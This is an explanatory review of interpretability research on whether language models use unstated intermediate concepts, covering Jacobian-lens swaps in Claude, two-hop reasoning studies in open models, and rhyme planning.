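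The method also works on planned words. After "The soldier marched into the night," the model continues "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens shows "fight" at the start of that second line. Swapping it for "light" changes the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". The word before the rhyme changes too, as expected if the model plans backward from the rhyme.

This couplet is weaker evidence than the carrot one in one respect, because the researchers changed the activations at every position, including the one where the model chose between "coming" and "morning". "Morning" often goes with "light", so moving the activations toward "light" might have made "morning" more likely even if the model had not yet planned an ending. In the carrot couplet, a change at the line break alone was enough.

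In another example, the intermediate is in a different language from the answer. When the prompt asks in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model gives the Chinese word for "big", but the lens shows the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. Swapping those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who reviewed the paper at Anthropic's invitation, is cautious about this case because he expects the vectors for a word and its translation to overlap considerably. If they do, the swap may be close to changing the answer directly.

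Nanda finds a decision task more convincing. The prompt gives the model a history of choices between A and B, ending in A, and tells it that the last outcome made it happy or sad. The model must then repeat its choice or switch, and answer with one letter. At the full stop that ends the prompt, the lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these between the two versions reversed the answer in both. The prompt names both strategies, but only the appropriate one appeared strongly in the lens. It's hard to see why the model would represent "switch" there unless it was using the decision to choose a letter.

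The researchers assembled 50 two-hop questions to measure how often swaps succeed. They picked each replacement at random from the same category as the true bridge entity, and counted a swap as successful only if the answer matching the replacement became the most likely next token. Swaps succeeded on 54% of trials in Haiku 4.5 and on 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Because the replacements were random and the criterion was strict, these rates are strong evidence that the bridge entity often affects the answer systematically, which neither memorised answers nor direct links would explain. The 30% to 46% of swaps that failed are harder to interpret. The model may have reached its answer by another route, or the vector for a single token may have captured too little of the concept. Gurnee and colleagues expect the second explanation to account for some of the failures.

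### Could the intermediate's vector contain the answer?

A swap could also succeed even if the model doesn't use the animal to look up the answer. Because spiders are associated with the number eight, the vector for "spider" may contain a little of the vector for "8", and the vector for "ant" a little of the vector for "6". Swapping the animals would then insert part of the new answer directly.

To test whether the animal swap worked only because it carried some of the answer, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves, "8" for "6", and compared the two kinds of swap over different ranges of layers. If so, both should start to take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% in depth. They conclude that the model represents and uses the intermediate before it has computed the answer.

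Swapping "8" for "6" does nothing in early layers. This is evidence against the "spider" vector containing any "8", even if the model has not computed "8" by then. If the vector did contain some "8", any activation with a lot of "spider" would too, and the answer swap could exchange it. Both kinds of swap could then act on this hidden answer from the same layer onward.

A related objection is that the representations of countries and their capitals may share geometry. The model may have a general "Frenchness" direction *F*, and represent France as *F* plus "country" and Paris as *F* plus "capital". Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, it could then work out in parallel that the topic is French and that the answer should be a capital, and add the two. Nanda regards this as the main alternative explanation of the two-hop swaps.

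The swap formula shows what this account predicts. With only two concepts, the change it makes simplifies to

(*c*ₛ − *c*ₜ)(*v*ₜ − *v*ₛ),

so a swap always moves the activation along the difference between the two vectors. Let *C* be a matching "Chineseness" direction. Then

- China − France = (*C* + country) − (*F* + country) = *C* − *F*
- Beijing − Paris = (*C* + capital) − (*F* + capital) = *C* − *F*.

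On the shared-direction account, swapping the countries and swapping the capitals would push the activation in exactly the same direction, though perhaps by different amounts, so it would be surprising if one swap worked in much earlier layers than the other. Nanda reasons similarly and considers this account unlikely because intermediate swaps are much more effective than answer swaps in the layers between the two steps.

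The comparison covers only successful swaps, and a median can hide prompts that behave differently. When Nanda and two collaborators repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba, the two kinds of swap had comparable effects on some prompts, so a shared direction remains possible for those prompts. A less accurate lens could also have blurred the difference, since their main replication averaged over only 25 passages.

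The 17% gap is also consistent with a model that adds cues, as long as the model stores the cues for a country separately from the names of capitals and combines them only in later layers. The gap is therefore stronger evidence against the simplest geometric version of parallel association than against parallel association in general.

### Which part of the representation affects the answer

The researchers defined the directions used in all of these swaps by their effect on output. To check that the results don't depend on this choice, they also built a probe for each unspoken intermediate. For each one, such as China, they collected prompts that imply it through different clues and ask different questions about it. The probe is the average activation over those prompts minus the average over all the intermediates. Because the questions vary, the answer to any single question should largely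 average out.

They then split each probe into the best approximation they could find with 25 J-lens vectors and the remainder. The approximation typically explained only 10–15% of the probe's variance. They swapped each part separately on 90 two-hop questions.

| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
| The part of the probe made of J-lens vectors | 61% |
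| The rest of the probe | 28% |
| The rest of the probe, with the J-lens part held at its original values | 6% |

The last row explains most of the effect in the row above it. After the researchers changed the rest of the probe, later layers could apparently rebuild the new concept in the form that the J-lens picks up. Preventing this nearly eliminated the effect.

So most of what a probe finds may have little direct influence on the answer, even though it carries information about the intermediate. Ma and Rui found the same gap between detecting a concept and showing its use in rhyming couplets, but here the detectable part and the part the model uses occur together in one activation. The experiment also makes it less plausible that the swaps work by inserting the answer itself, because a probe averaged over many questions had the same success rate as the J-lens vectors for the words themselves.

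### Intermediate numbers

Arithmetic allows a test with more than one intermediate. Opus 4.5 correctly completes "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. The natural way to do this is to compute 21, then 42, then 49, none of which appear in the prompt.

In the first third of the network, the J-lens shows none of the numbers 21, 42 and 49. All three rise together through the next layers, then separate at about 71% of the network's depth in the order the calculation requires. The number 21 reaches the top of the list first, 42 follows about 8% of the network's depth later, and 49 reaches the top only in the final layers.

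Readings like this can mislead, as Liu and colleagues found when final answers became readable before the bridge entities. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also ran activation patching experiments, and found that changing each number affects the result at the same layers where the number appears. Nanda points out that these experiments estimated the numbers' representations from average differences in activations, without the J-lens, so the result is less likely to be an artefact of the lens. The steps may still be less sharply separated than they appear, because Gurnee and colleagues sampled only some of the layers.

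It would be very difficult to get 49 by adding up associations. No plausible body of text links these particular numbers to 49, and 42 depends on 21 in a way that a sum of separate cues for "4", "17" and "2" does not capture. The arithmetic example is therefore some of the clearest evidence in the paper for ordered steps, although problems of this kind have an unusually strict order.

Another experiment involves a number that the model works out from the layout of a text. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 passages with fixed-width lines and asked how many characters a line contained. For one passage, the model answered "46". When they swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties inside the model, it answered "65". When the question asked only for the first letter of the count, the answer changed from "F" to "S", consistent with "forty" becoming "sixty".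 The model never writes the number in this version, so the count is a latent step. Across 11 passages, answers to both questions reliably followed the swap.

The same swap did not affect where the model put a line break when it continued the passage. Line breaks also depend on line length, but the J-lens showed almost no numbers during that task. The model apparently tracks line length in another form when it only has to wrap text, and produces a number that later steps can use when a question requires one.

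### One swap under several questions

If later parts of the network use a country as an input, the same swap should work for any question about that country. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model prompts such as "the capital of France is" and "France is on the continent of", and swapped France for China in the same way each time. The model answered with China's capital, language and continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds a currency question, where the answer became "Yuan". It argues that the answers would not all have changed together if each question drew on its own stored version of the country.

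The systematic version of this test used four countries, four months, four animals and four number words, with four questions for each category. Swapping every ordered pair within a category gave 192 trials (4 categories × 12 pairs × 4 questions). The swap succeeded in 76 trials (40%) at normal strength and 101 (53%) at double strength. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the Hugging Face platform, describes this as meaningful evidence that the model reuses concepts, but not that the concept has perfect control over the answer.

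A swap's success depended on how closely the original activation aligned with the J-lens vector for the source concept. Countries aligned best and swapped most reliably, while number words aligned worst and swapped poorly. When the lens detects little of a concept, there is little to exchange, so a failed swap may mean that the vector represents the concept poorly. Gurnee and colleagues also say the model may calculate with small whole numbers in some other way.

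These 192 trials are less direct evidence about latent steps than the 50 two-hop questions. The prompt names the country, so the swap may simply make the model process "China" where it read "France", and each question then needs only one fact. The trials also show that a single representation can serve different questions. A model that adds cues could do this too, since cues for China could support Beijing, Chinese and Asia at once, and the model could use the question to select among them.

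### Information that the answer doesn't use

The line-break results suggest that a model can use the same information through more than one route to its output. A test with Spanish passages shows this more directly. The researchers never named the language and gave the model four kinds of task: continuing the passage, spotting a sentence in another language, naming the passage's language, and answering a question that depends on that language. They then swapped the concept of Spanish for French at the positions of the question.

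| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Does the passage switch language partway? | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the swap changed answers to the language question and the questions that built on it on essentially every trial. It hardly affected continuation or the search for a foreign sentence. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens at similar rates in all four kinds of task, so only the swap reveals which tasks use it.

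The swap didn't change the passage, so the model could still have drawn on the Spanish words there to continue it. Those words were also available when the model had to name an author, yet its answer matched the swapped-in language. For that question, at least, the model seems to have used the language as an explicit intermediate.

In a blunter test, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position over a band of layers, excluding those for words the model was already likely to say next. With the widest band, accuracy on the 50 two-hop questions fell almost to zero, while scores on multiple-choice tests and sentiment classification barely changed. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer at once, as one would expect if the removed directions carried steps that the model could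 otherwise write down. But the damage extended beyond multi-step reasoning to trivia, translation and summarising, so the test shows that two-hop answers need these directions but doesn't show what the directions do.

### Other models, including models that loop

*J-Space* applied the lens to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers, using a prompt about the animal that spins webs. "Spiders" topped the lens's list of words in layers 22 to 24, and words such as "legs" and "claws" followed at layer 25. This matches what the Anthropic team saw in Claude, but *J-Space* did not swap the concept for another, so the result doesn't show that the model used it.

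*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) reports a fuller replication. Wang and Reid wrote their own version of the experiments and began with Qwen3.6-27B, the model Nanda's group had used. The country, month, animal and number swaps succeeded on 80 of 192 trials, or 42%, close to the 40% in Claude. Swaps of bridge entities in two-hop questions succeeded on 47 of 90. Without intervention, the model answered only 57 of those questions correctly, so its knowledge of the facts probably limited the result.

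Wang and Reid were mainly interested in looped transformers, which run the same layers several times before producing a token. Ouro-2.6B sends its activations through a stack of 48 layers four times. Swaps held through loops 2, 3 and 4 succeeded in 38% of the 192 trials, about as often as in Qwen, while swaps in loop 2 alone succeeded in only 21%.

They tracked the ranks of the competing answers to find out why these swaps failed. In the failed trials where they changed only loop 2, the new answer reached a median rank of 7 by the end of that loop, then fell to 44 by the end of loop 4, while the original answer returned to first place. The later loops seem to have recomputed the original concept from the prompt. Swaps in loop 4 alone failed because the original answer was already in first place by then, and the change raised the new one only to a median rank of 11.

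A swap that leaves the output unchanged doesn't prove that the model never used the intermediate. In Ouro, a swap could successfully change the intermediate and still not affect the final answer, because the model computed the intermediate a second time. Holding a swap in place over many layers avoids this problem but gives less information about when the model uses the concept.

The other looped model, Huginn-0125, repeats a core of four layers 16 times. Swaps succeeded on only 25 of the 192 trials and 5 of the 90 two-hop questions. Much of this is due to Huginn's limited ability, as it answered only 25 of the 90 correctly without a swap. Doubling the swap strength, which had helped in Claude, cut the success rate from 38% to 7% in Ouro and from 13% to 1% in Huginn.

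One of Wang and Reid's riddles shows what may happen when the intermediate is missing. They asked "what currency was used in the boot-shaped country before 2002?" Ouro correctly answered the Italian lira, and the lens showed "Italy" growing stronger over its four loops and "euro" weakening after loop 2. Huginn answered the euro, and the lens showed almost no trace of Italy at any depth. Wang and Reid attribute the mistake to a shortcut, a surface association between "2002", "currency" and the euro. This is plausible for this one answer, although the lens could have missed a representation of Italy that did not match any single token.

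### Countries in pictures

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extended the J-lens to models that take images as well as text. To test whether a model uses an intermediate that comes from a picture and is never mentioned in the text, they showed Qwen3-VL-8B a national flag and asked for the country's capital. The model has to identify the country and then recall its capital, unless it has learned to link flags with capitals directly.

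In Huang and Wang's main example, the picture is a Canadian flag. Swapping the vectors for "Canada" and "Australia" changed the model's answer when the question asked for the country, but when it asked for the capital, the answer was still "Ottawa". They then replaced a much larger part of the representation, using up to 25 directions for each country, and the answer became "Canberra", so the failure of the smaller swap doesn't show that there is a direct link.

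They chose these directions by finding the J-lens vectors that best reconstructed what was distinctive about the activation. For Canada, the set includes "Canadian" and "maple" as well as the country's name. If *P* is the projection onto the combined directions of both countries, the new activation is

new *h* = (*I* − *P*)*h*(Canada) + *Ph*(Australia),

where *h*(Australia) comes from a run in which the model saw an Australian flag and the same question. Over many pairs of flags, even five directions per country chosen in this way redirected nearly every capital answer. A broader set of words that only name the country, with about eight directions each, redirected fewer than half.

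Huang and Wang take this to mean that a country's name captures only part of the model's representation of the country. They may well be right, but the larger intervention again raises the possibility that they copied the answer along with the country. The Australian run was itself going to answer "Canberra", and they copied from it at every layer. They excluded the capitals' names when choosing directions, which helps, but the remaining directions may still overlap with those names. In the extreme case, copying the whole activation changed every answer in several of their tests, but this is no evidence of which concepts the model used.

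The same kind of intervention gave mixed results on other questions. Changing Ireland to Tunisia changed the capital to "Tunis" and the currency code to "TND", but the internet domain and calling code did not become Tunisia's. The intervention sometimes worked on longer chains. For a question about the administrative division that contains the capital, changing Canada to Greece turned "Ottawa, Ontario" into "Athens, Attica".

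On a question about airports, the model correctly gave "CPH", the code for Copenhagen's airport, when the source country was Denmark. After the intervention changed the country to Jamaica, the model gave "SIN", the code for Singapore, instead of "KIN", for Kingston. This would have counted as a success if the experiment had only measured whether "CPH" disappeared. Across 40 questions of this longer kind, changing the representations of both the country and its capital gave the right new answer more often than changing the country's alone.

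Huang and Wang also measured how much the original answers depended on the country. They ran the model with the flag and again with a plain grey image, then moved the country components between the runs. Using up to 35 directions, they recovered about 85% of the correct capitals by inserting the components into the grey-image run. Replacing the components in the flag run usually left the answer correct, and they were both necessary and sufficient in only 15% of cases.

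The model can therefore use the country to find the capital, but it often finds the capital without the components that were removed. It may map the flag directly to the capital, or it may represent the country partly in directions that were not selected. When the researchers repeated the test with 25 directions on nine models from three families, the share of answers that depended on the country components fell as the models got larger.

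## Finding and changing the bridge entity in open-weight models

Only Anthropic can run experiments like these on Claude, but outside researchers can inspect any model whose weights are public. They were looking for bridge entities in such models well before the Dallas experiment, at first with interventions much weaker than a swap. Their studies cover far more questions than the Claude work, and several also examine questions the model gets wrong.

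### Does the model recall the bridge, and does the recall matter?

In 2024 Yang and colleagues tested whether Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters answer two-hop prompts by first recalling the bridge entity. In a prompt about the mother of the singer of "Superstition", the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. The researchers used 45,595 prompts of 52 types and measured each hop separately.

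For the first hop, they applied the logit lens to the residual stream at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" and measured the log probability of the first token of Stevie Wonder's name. They used this number as the measure of the model's recall of the bridge entity. Then they changed the phrase so it no longer described Stevie Wonder, either by naming another song ("the singer of 'Thriller'") or by changing the relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"). If the model resolves the description, recall should be higher with the original phrase.

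When the song changed, this was true at the best layer for 71% of prompts in the smallest model and 78% in the largest, against 50% by chance. When the relation changed, the figures were 63% and 76%. The second comparison is stricter because both versions contain the word "Superstition", so merely associating the song with its singer would raise recall in both.

For the second hop, Yang and colleagues compared the model's predictions after the two-hop prompt with its predictions after the one-hop prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If *p*₂ and *p*₁ are the two probability distributions over the next token, their consistency score is

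*C* = −½*H*(*p*₂, *p*₁) − ½*H*(*p*₁, *p*₂),

where *H* is the cross-entropy, which is larger when the distributions disagree. They then asked whether a small push toward Stevie Wonder would raise this score. Writing *R* for recall and *x* for the activation, the push replaces *x* with *x* + *α*∇*R*, which moves it in the direction that raises recall fastest. By the chain rule, the rate at which consistency changes at *α* = 0 is

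d*C*/d*α* = ∇*C* · ∇*R*.

The test therefore checks whether the direction that raises recall and the direction that raises consistency are less than 90 degrees apart. Two random directions would pass half the time. The models passed on 64%, 65% and 61% of prompts, in order of size, so the evidence for the second hop was weaker than for the first and did not improve with scale.

This test is much weaker than a swap because it records only the direction of an effect, not its size, and nobody checked whether the answer changed. A model that adds up cues could also pass, because strengthening "Stevie Wonder" in the activation would make everything connected with him more likely, including his mother.

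When the song changed, both hops succeeded on at most 46% of prompts in the smallest model, compared with 25% expected by chance. But two unrelated events with frequencies of 71% and 64% would occur together about 45% of the time, so 46% is not evidence that the model tends to recall the bridge on the same prompts where recalling it helps.

Results varied widely between types of question. For prompts about the president of the country with a given national anthem, the second-hop test succeeded 82% to 89% of the time in all three models. Yang and colleagues found strong evidence for both hops in up to 23% of question types. They expect their method to underestimate latent reasoning, since it examines one layer and one token position at a time.

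### When the second lookup comes too late

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) asked where in the network each hop happens. Their standard example is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", with John Lennon as the bridge and Yoko Ono as the answer. They studied four LLaMA models and two Pythia models, with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters.

From a set of 82,020 questions, the researchers removed those that a model could answer from a shortened version, such as "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". They then sampled two groups of questions for each model. In one, the model answered the full question correctly and knew the first fact. In the other, it knew both facts separately but failed to combine them.

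To find the bridge entity, they used Patchscopes, which gets the model to describe its own activations. They recorded an activation from the original question and inserted it into an unrelated prompt that lists names with short descriptions and ends in a placeholder "x". If the activation represents John Lennon, the model may continue by naming and describing him. Patchscopes can detect entities in early layers, where the logit lens often fails.

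The table gives the average layer at which each entity first became readable in questions the model answered correctly. The last two columns cover questions it answered incorrectly.

| Model (layers) | Bridge, at the end of its description | Answer, at the last word | Failures fixed by back-patching the description | Failures fixed by back-patching the last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 16.2 | 41% | 42% |
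| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 16.9 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 13.5 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 30.7 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 14.1 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 13.5 | 63% | 62% |

In every model, the bridge appeared before the answer on average, which is the order latent two-hop reasoning requires. However, Patchscopes found the bridge in only about half to three quarters of the correct cases.

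The layer numbers also depend heavily on the measurement tool. In LLaMA 2 7B, Patchscopes first detected the bridge at about layer 9, while the recall measure used by Yang and colleagues gave its clearest signal at layer 31, at the top of the network. These are slightly different measurements, a first appearance and a peak, but the gap is a reason not to treat either layer as the one where the model "computes" the bridge.

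Biran and colleagues also looked for information moving from the description to the last word. In one test, they stopped the last word from attending to the end of the description over seven consecutive layers and checked whether the model still answered correctly. With this test and two ways of reading the activations, they found signs of this movement in 78% to 97% of correct cases. Blocking attention could only make a right answer wrong, so it shows that the last word needs something from the description, which might be the bridge or some other cue.

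The order of the two lookups suggested an explanation for the failures. Suppose the layers that can retrieve John Lennon's spouse are mostly in the lower half of the network. If the model identifies Lennon only after those layers, it has the right person but has passed the place where it could look up his wife. Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching:

1. Run the question and record the activation at one position and one layer.
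2. Run the same question again, and insert that activation at the same position in an earlier layer.
3. Let the model continue normally from there.

This lets the earlier layers run again on the result of later processing. A looped transformer is designed to do something similar.

Back-patching at the better of the two positions corrected between 36% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model. A corrected answer is much more informative than one that merely changes. The inserted activation came from the model's own run on the same question, so the researchers did not supply the bridge entity, and the model evidently already had most of what it needed to answer.

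These rates are upper limits, however. Biran and colleagues counted a failure as fixed if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs. Some of the successes could be luck, and nobody knows in advance which pair will work. They therefore don't propose back-patching as a practical way to answer questions.

It is also unclear what the extra layers do. Patchscopes could already decode the correct answer at the last word in 33% to 65% of the failed questions, so back-patching there may sometimes have strengthened an answer the model had already found, without a second lookup. The timing evidence is mixed. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge appeared three layers later in failures than in successes, but the difference was small in most of the other models, and in two of them the bridge appeared slightly earlier in failures. It is plausible that the second lookup comes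 too late for some questions, but back-patching alone can't establish this. The experiment also didn't replace John Lennon with another musician, so it doesn't show that the answer would change with the bridge.

### Inserting the missing entity

In an earlier experiment, described in *Memory Injections*, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023) supplied the bridge entity directly. They suspected that models often fail on two-hop questions because they don't recall the unstated entity. For instance, GPT-2 Small could place the Great Barrier Reef off the coast of Australia but had trouble when the prompt called it "the largest coral reef system in the world".

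They converted the tokens of the missing name, such as "The Great Barrier Reef", into a vector *b* by running the model's output matrix in reverse. They then added *τb* to the output of one attention layer, where *τ* sets the strength. This is steering rather than a swap because it removes nothing. They tried many combinations of layer and strength on GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Large, using 106 hand-written prompts and 1,000 generated ones.

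With the best combination for each model and set of prompts, the probability of the correct next token rose by an average of 45% and 68% in the two models on the hand-written prompts, and by 424% and 204% on the generated ones. The gains depended on what was injected. Common but unrelated words usually lowered the probability, and in the one case where they tended to help, they raised it by at most 18%.

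The largest percentage increases are the least impressive because they start from very low probabilities. On the generated prompts, GPT-2 Small gave the right answer an average probability of less than 0.1% before the injection, and even a fivefold increase leaves it below 1%. The model did no better when the prompt named the bridge entity outright, so it mostly lacked the second fact, and a missing bridge entity can't have been the main reason for its poor performance.

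Individual hand-written examples are clearer. For the prompt "The highest peak in the world is located in the", injecting "Mount Everest" raised the probability of "Himalayan" from 3% to 23%. For a prompt about the birthplace of Microsoft's founder, injecting "Bill Gates" raised "Seattle" only from 1.6% to 2.4%.

In both cases the injection moved the model toward the right answer, but a simple association between Everest and the Himalayas would have the same effect. A better control than random words would be to inject another mountain, such as Kilimanjaro, and check whether the model then names a place in Africa. Without a competing entity, it's hard to tell whether GPT-2 used the injected name to look up an answer or just became more likely to mention things associated with it.

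### The Dallas circuit in Gemma and Llama

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) made the methods of the earlier Claude 3.5 Haiku study available for open models by releasing *circuit-tracer*, a software library that builds attribution graphs and intervenes on their features. They also reproduced the Dallas circuit in Google's Gemma 2 2B. The replication isn't fully independent, because Anthropic supported the work through its fellows programme and two researchers from the original study mentored it. But the library is free and works on models with up to 14 billion parameters, so other groups can repeat the experiment or look for cases where it fails.

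The library also works through a website, Neuronpedia, where users can suppress a group of features without writing code. In a demonstration in Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, suppressing the "capital" step in the Dallas question changed the model's answer from "Austin" to "Texas". Haiku's answer had changed in the same way, and each result is consistent with both the two-step account and parallel association.

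*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits through the model's feed-forward neurons instead of using transcoders. Many researchers had considered these neurons too hard to interpret. Because the neurons are part of the model itself, the circuits have no reconstruction errors.

They wrote 50 questions in the Dallas style for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On the Dallas question, their method picked out 257 neurons that contributed strongly to the output. Another model had automatically generated descriptions of the neurons, and they selected by hand 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions. They sorted these into six groups: Dallas, state, Texas, capital, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues had found essentially the same groups in Haiku, using a different kind of unit.

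Arora and colleagues then multiplied the activations of each group by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", which had also made little difference in Haiku. When they suppressed the Texas group, which has only two of the model's hundreds of thousands of neurons, the model still named state capitals, but those of other states.

The answer therefore became wrong in a predictable way, staying in the right category but losing its connection to Texas. This is stronger evidence than an arbitrary error, but weaker than the California swap in Haiku, because the researchers did not specify which state should replace Texas. They also chose a separate multiplier for each group, and negative multipliers may exaggerate a group's importance, as in Haiku.

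Across all 50 questions, Arora and colleagues scaled the activation of one neuron from the "say a capital" group to between zero and twice its normal value. In a majority of questions, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, which is the bridge entity. They take this as evidence that the model maps states to capitals in its hidden activations. The result shows that the state is available to the model just before it answers, and that changing a single neuron can determine whether the model outputs the state or its capital. The experiment doesn't establish whether that neuron takes the state as an input or adds support for capitals in general.

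### Carrying a country from one question to another

A more demanding test uses prompts that never name a country or ask for a capital. Given "Toronto, Ottawa. Sydney, Canberra. Mumbai, New Delhi. Shanghai,", the model should continue with "Beijing". It has to infer from the examples that each city is followed by its country's capital. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) used puzzles like this to study Gemma 2 27B. The starting point could be a city, a university or a landmark, and the answer could be a capital or an international calling code, but the bridge was always the country. With 20 examples in the prompt, the model was highly accurate.

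The experiment used activation patching between puzzles with different kinds of answers. The donor might be "Shenzhen, 86. Nantes, 33. Oshawa,", where the answer is Canada's calling code, 1. The recipient might be "Lausanne, Bern. Okinawa, Tokyo. Florence,", where the answer is Rome. The researchers replaced the output of a few attention heads at the recipient's last token with the output of the same heads in the donor run.

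If those heads carry the answer, the patch should push the model toward "1". If they carry the country, the model should combine Canada with the recipient prompt's request for a capital and answer "Ottawa", which is not the right answer to either prompt. The second effect was especially strong for one pair of heads in layer 24. When the researchers patched this pair from university-and-calling-code puzzles into city-and-capital puzzles, the capital of the patched-in country became the model's top answer more than 40% of the time and reached the top ten at least 73% of the time. Before the patch, it typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands.

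This design addresses the objection that Huang and Wang's flag experiment might have copied part of the answer along with the country. Here the donor run would have answered with a calling code, so the patch is very unlikely to have contained "Ottawa", unless the model represents a country's capital whenever it represents the country, whatever the question.

These heads also had similar activations for puzzles about the same country, even when the starting points and answers were of different kinds. Other heads, mostly in deeper layers, tracked whether the answer should be a capital or a code. They behaved much the same when the researchers shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt still called for a capital but no longer contained a consistent pattern.

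That separation makes the result somewhat ambiguous, because a model that only added "Canadian" cues to "capital" cues would also produce "Ottawa" after the patch. The experiment makes it very likely that Gemma represents the country separately from the answer and uses it. Most of the other heads are deeper in the model, which fits a sequence of steps, but the experiment doesn't show how the model combines the country with the "capital" cues.

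The country's effect depended on the number of examples. With only two, the same patch made little difference, and in about 30% of cases the predicted capital still ranked around 1,000th or worse. Yet the heads already distinguished countries to some extent, so the concept was detectable before it had much influence on the output, as with the rhyme information that Ma and Rui found in smaller models.

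The smaller Gemma 2 2B was much less accurate on these puzzles, and its version of the mechanism was weaker and noisier. The larger model showed similar signs of the mechanism on a second set of puzzles, in which a company links a product to a founder or headquarters, but answered them less accurately.

### Do the hops appear in order?

Studies by Biran and colleagues and others encouraged the simple view that lower layers compute the bridge entity, middle layers pass it on, and upper layers compute the answer. Liu and colleagues dispute this view, citing a layer-order inversion in which the final answer becomes readable at an earlier layer than a bridge entity. Such an inversion would be a serious problem for the view because information in a transformer moves only upward through the layers during one pass. An answer present at layer 4 can't depend on a bridge that the model first computes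 at layer 6.

Liu and colleagues used Patchscopes on GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, with questions of two to four hops that each model answered correctly. In two-hop questions, the bridge entity became readable before the answer on average, which supports the traditional order. In Llama 3 8B, the average layers were 4.6 for the bridge and 10.1 for the answer. But among individual questions in which both entities were readable, the answer appeared at an earlier layer than the first bridge entity in 37% of two-hop questions, 46% of three-hop questions and 70% of four-hop questions.

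The two-hop figure is surprisingly high, given that they also say they saw no inversion in two-hop questions. That statement is true only of the averages. An average gap like the one Biran and colleagues found can therefore exist even when the order is reversed in a large minority of cases.

The evidence for inversion is mixed. On average, the final answer came before the first bridge entity only for four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B (layer 4.2 versus layer 5.6). In GPT-J, the final answer came after the first bridge entity even for four-hop questions, though it sometimes came before later bridge entities.

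Patchscopes is also least reliable in these early layers. With little information to decode, the model may produce a common country or city that happens to be the answer. To address this, Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the tenth of the outputs most similar to the question. The inversion in Llama's four-hop questions remained, which makes it less likely to be pure noise. Even so, later layers may be able to use a bridge entity before Patchscopes can decode it, in which case the order of first appearance would be weak evidence of the order of computation.

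An early answer might also be a guess that the model later ignores. To test whether the model uses it, Liu and colleagues ran each question again with random noise added to the subject. They copied single activations from the noisy run into the normal one and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, disrupting the early layers at the last few words did more damage than disrupting the subject itself, especially on longer questions. Disrupting those layers did much less damage in Llama 3 8B, the stronger model.

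Liu and colleagues think the last words of a question can trigger a direct, intuition-like recall of the answer, and that weaker models rely on this recall more. The intervention shows that information about the subject reaches those words early and affects the output. But this information need not be the answer, and adding noise can only lower the model's confidence in the correct answer. The researchers acknowledge that their account of intuition is still a hypothesis.

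They describe the model's answer as a mixture of routes. For a two-hop question, their formula amounts to

P(answer) ≈ *s* × P(bridge | subject) × P(answer | bridge) + *d* × P(answer | direct recall) + other routes,

where *s* and *d* are the weights of the step-by-step route and the direct one. On this view, earlier researchers saw an orderly sequence because it was the most probable route in the questions they studied. Back-patching also gets a different explanation. Instead of giving the model a second chance to look up Lennon's spouse, it may strengthen an early, direct recall of Yoko Ono. Both explanations predict that more failures will become correct, so the success rate can't decide between them.

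If the formula is roughly right, swapping the bridge entity should change the answer when *s* is large but not when *d* is large. Liu and colleagues didn't perform swaps or estimate the weights. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, swaps of the intermediate took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answer. Because that comparison is based on changes in the output, it isn't affected by early guesses that the model never uses. However, it covers only successful swaps, where the step-by-step route is most likely to dominate.

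## Planned words in open-weight models

Researchers have looked in open-weight models for the kind of rhyme planning found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and their conclusions appear to conflict. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning "a universal mechanism" that is present in models with one billion parameters or more. Hanna and Ameisen found that even a model with 14 billion parameters rarely plans a line of verse far ahead. Ma and Rui tested 14 models and found only one that uses a rhyme stored at the line break.

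The studies differ more in their conclusions than in their measurements. The researchers changed activations at different positions, used different tools, and defined success differently.

### Steering toward another rhyme

Maar and colleagues wanted a method simple enough to use on many models, so they worked with families of rhyming words, such as all the words in "-ight", and mostly left single words aside. For each of ten families, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines. They used 85 of these to build steering vectors and 20 to test them. To steer from family *A* to family *B*, they computed

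*s* = 1.5 × (average activation on lines ending in *B* − average activation on lines ending in *A*)

at one layer and one token position. They then added *s* at that position in a new couplet and let the model write the second line. The position was either the last word of the first line or the line break after it.

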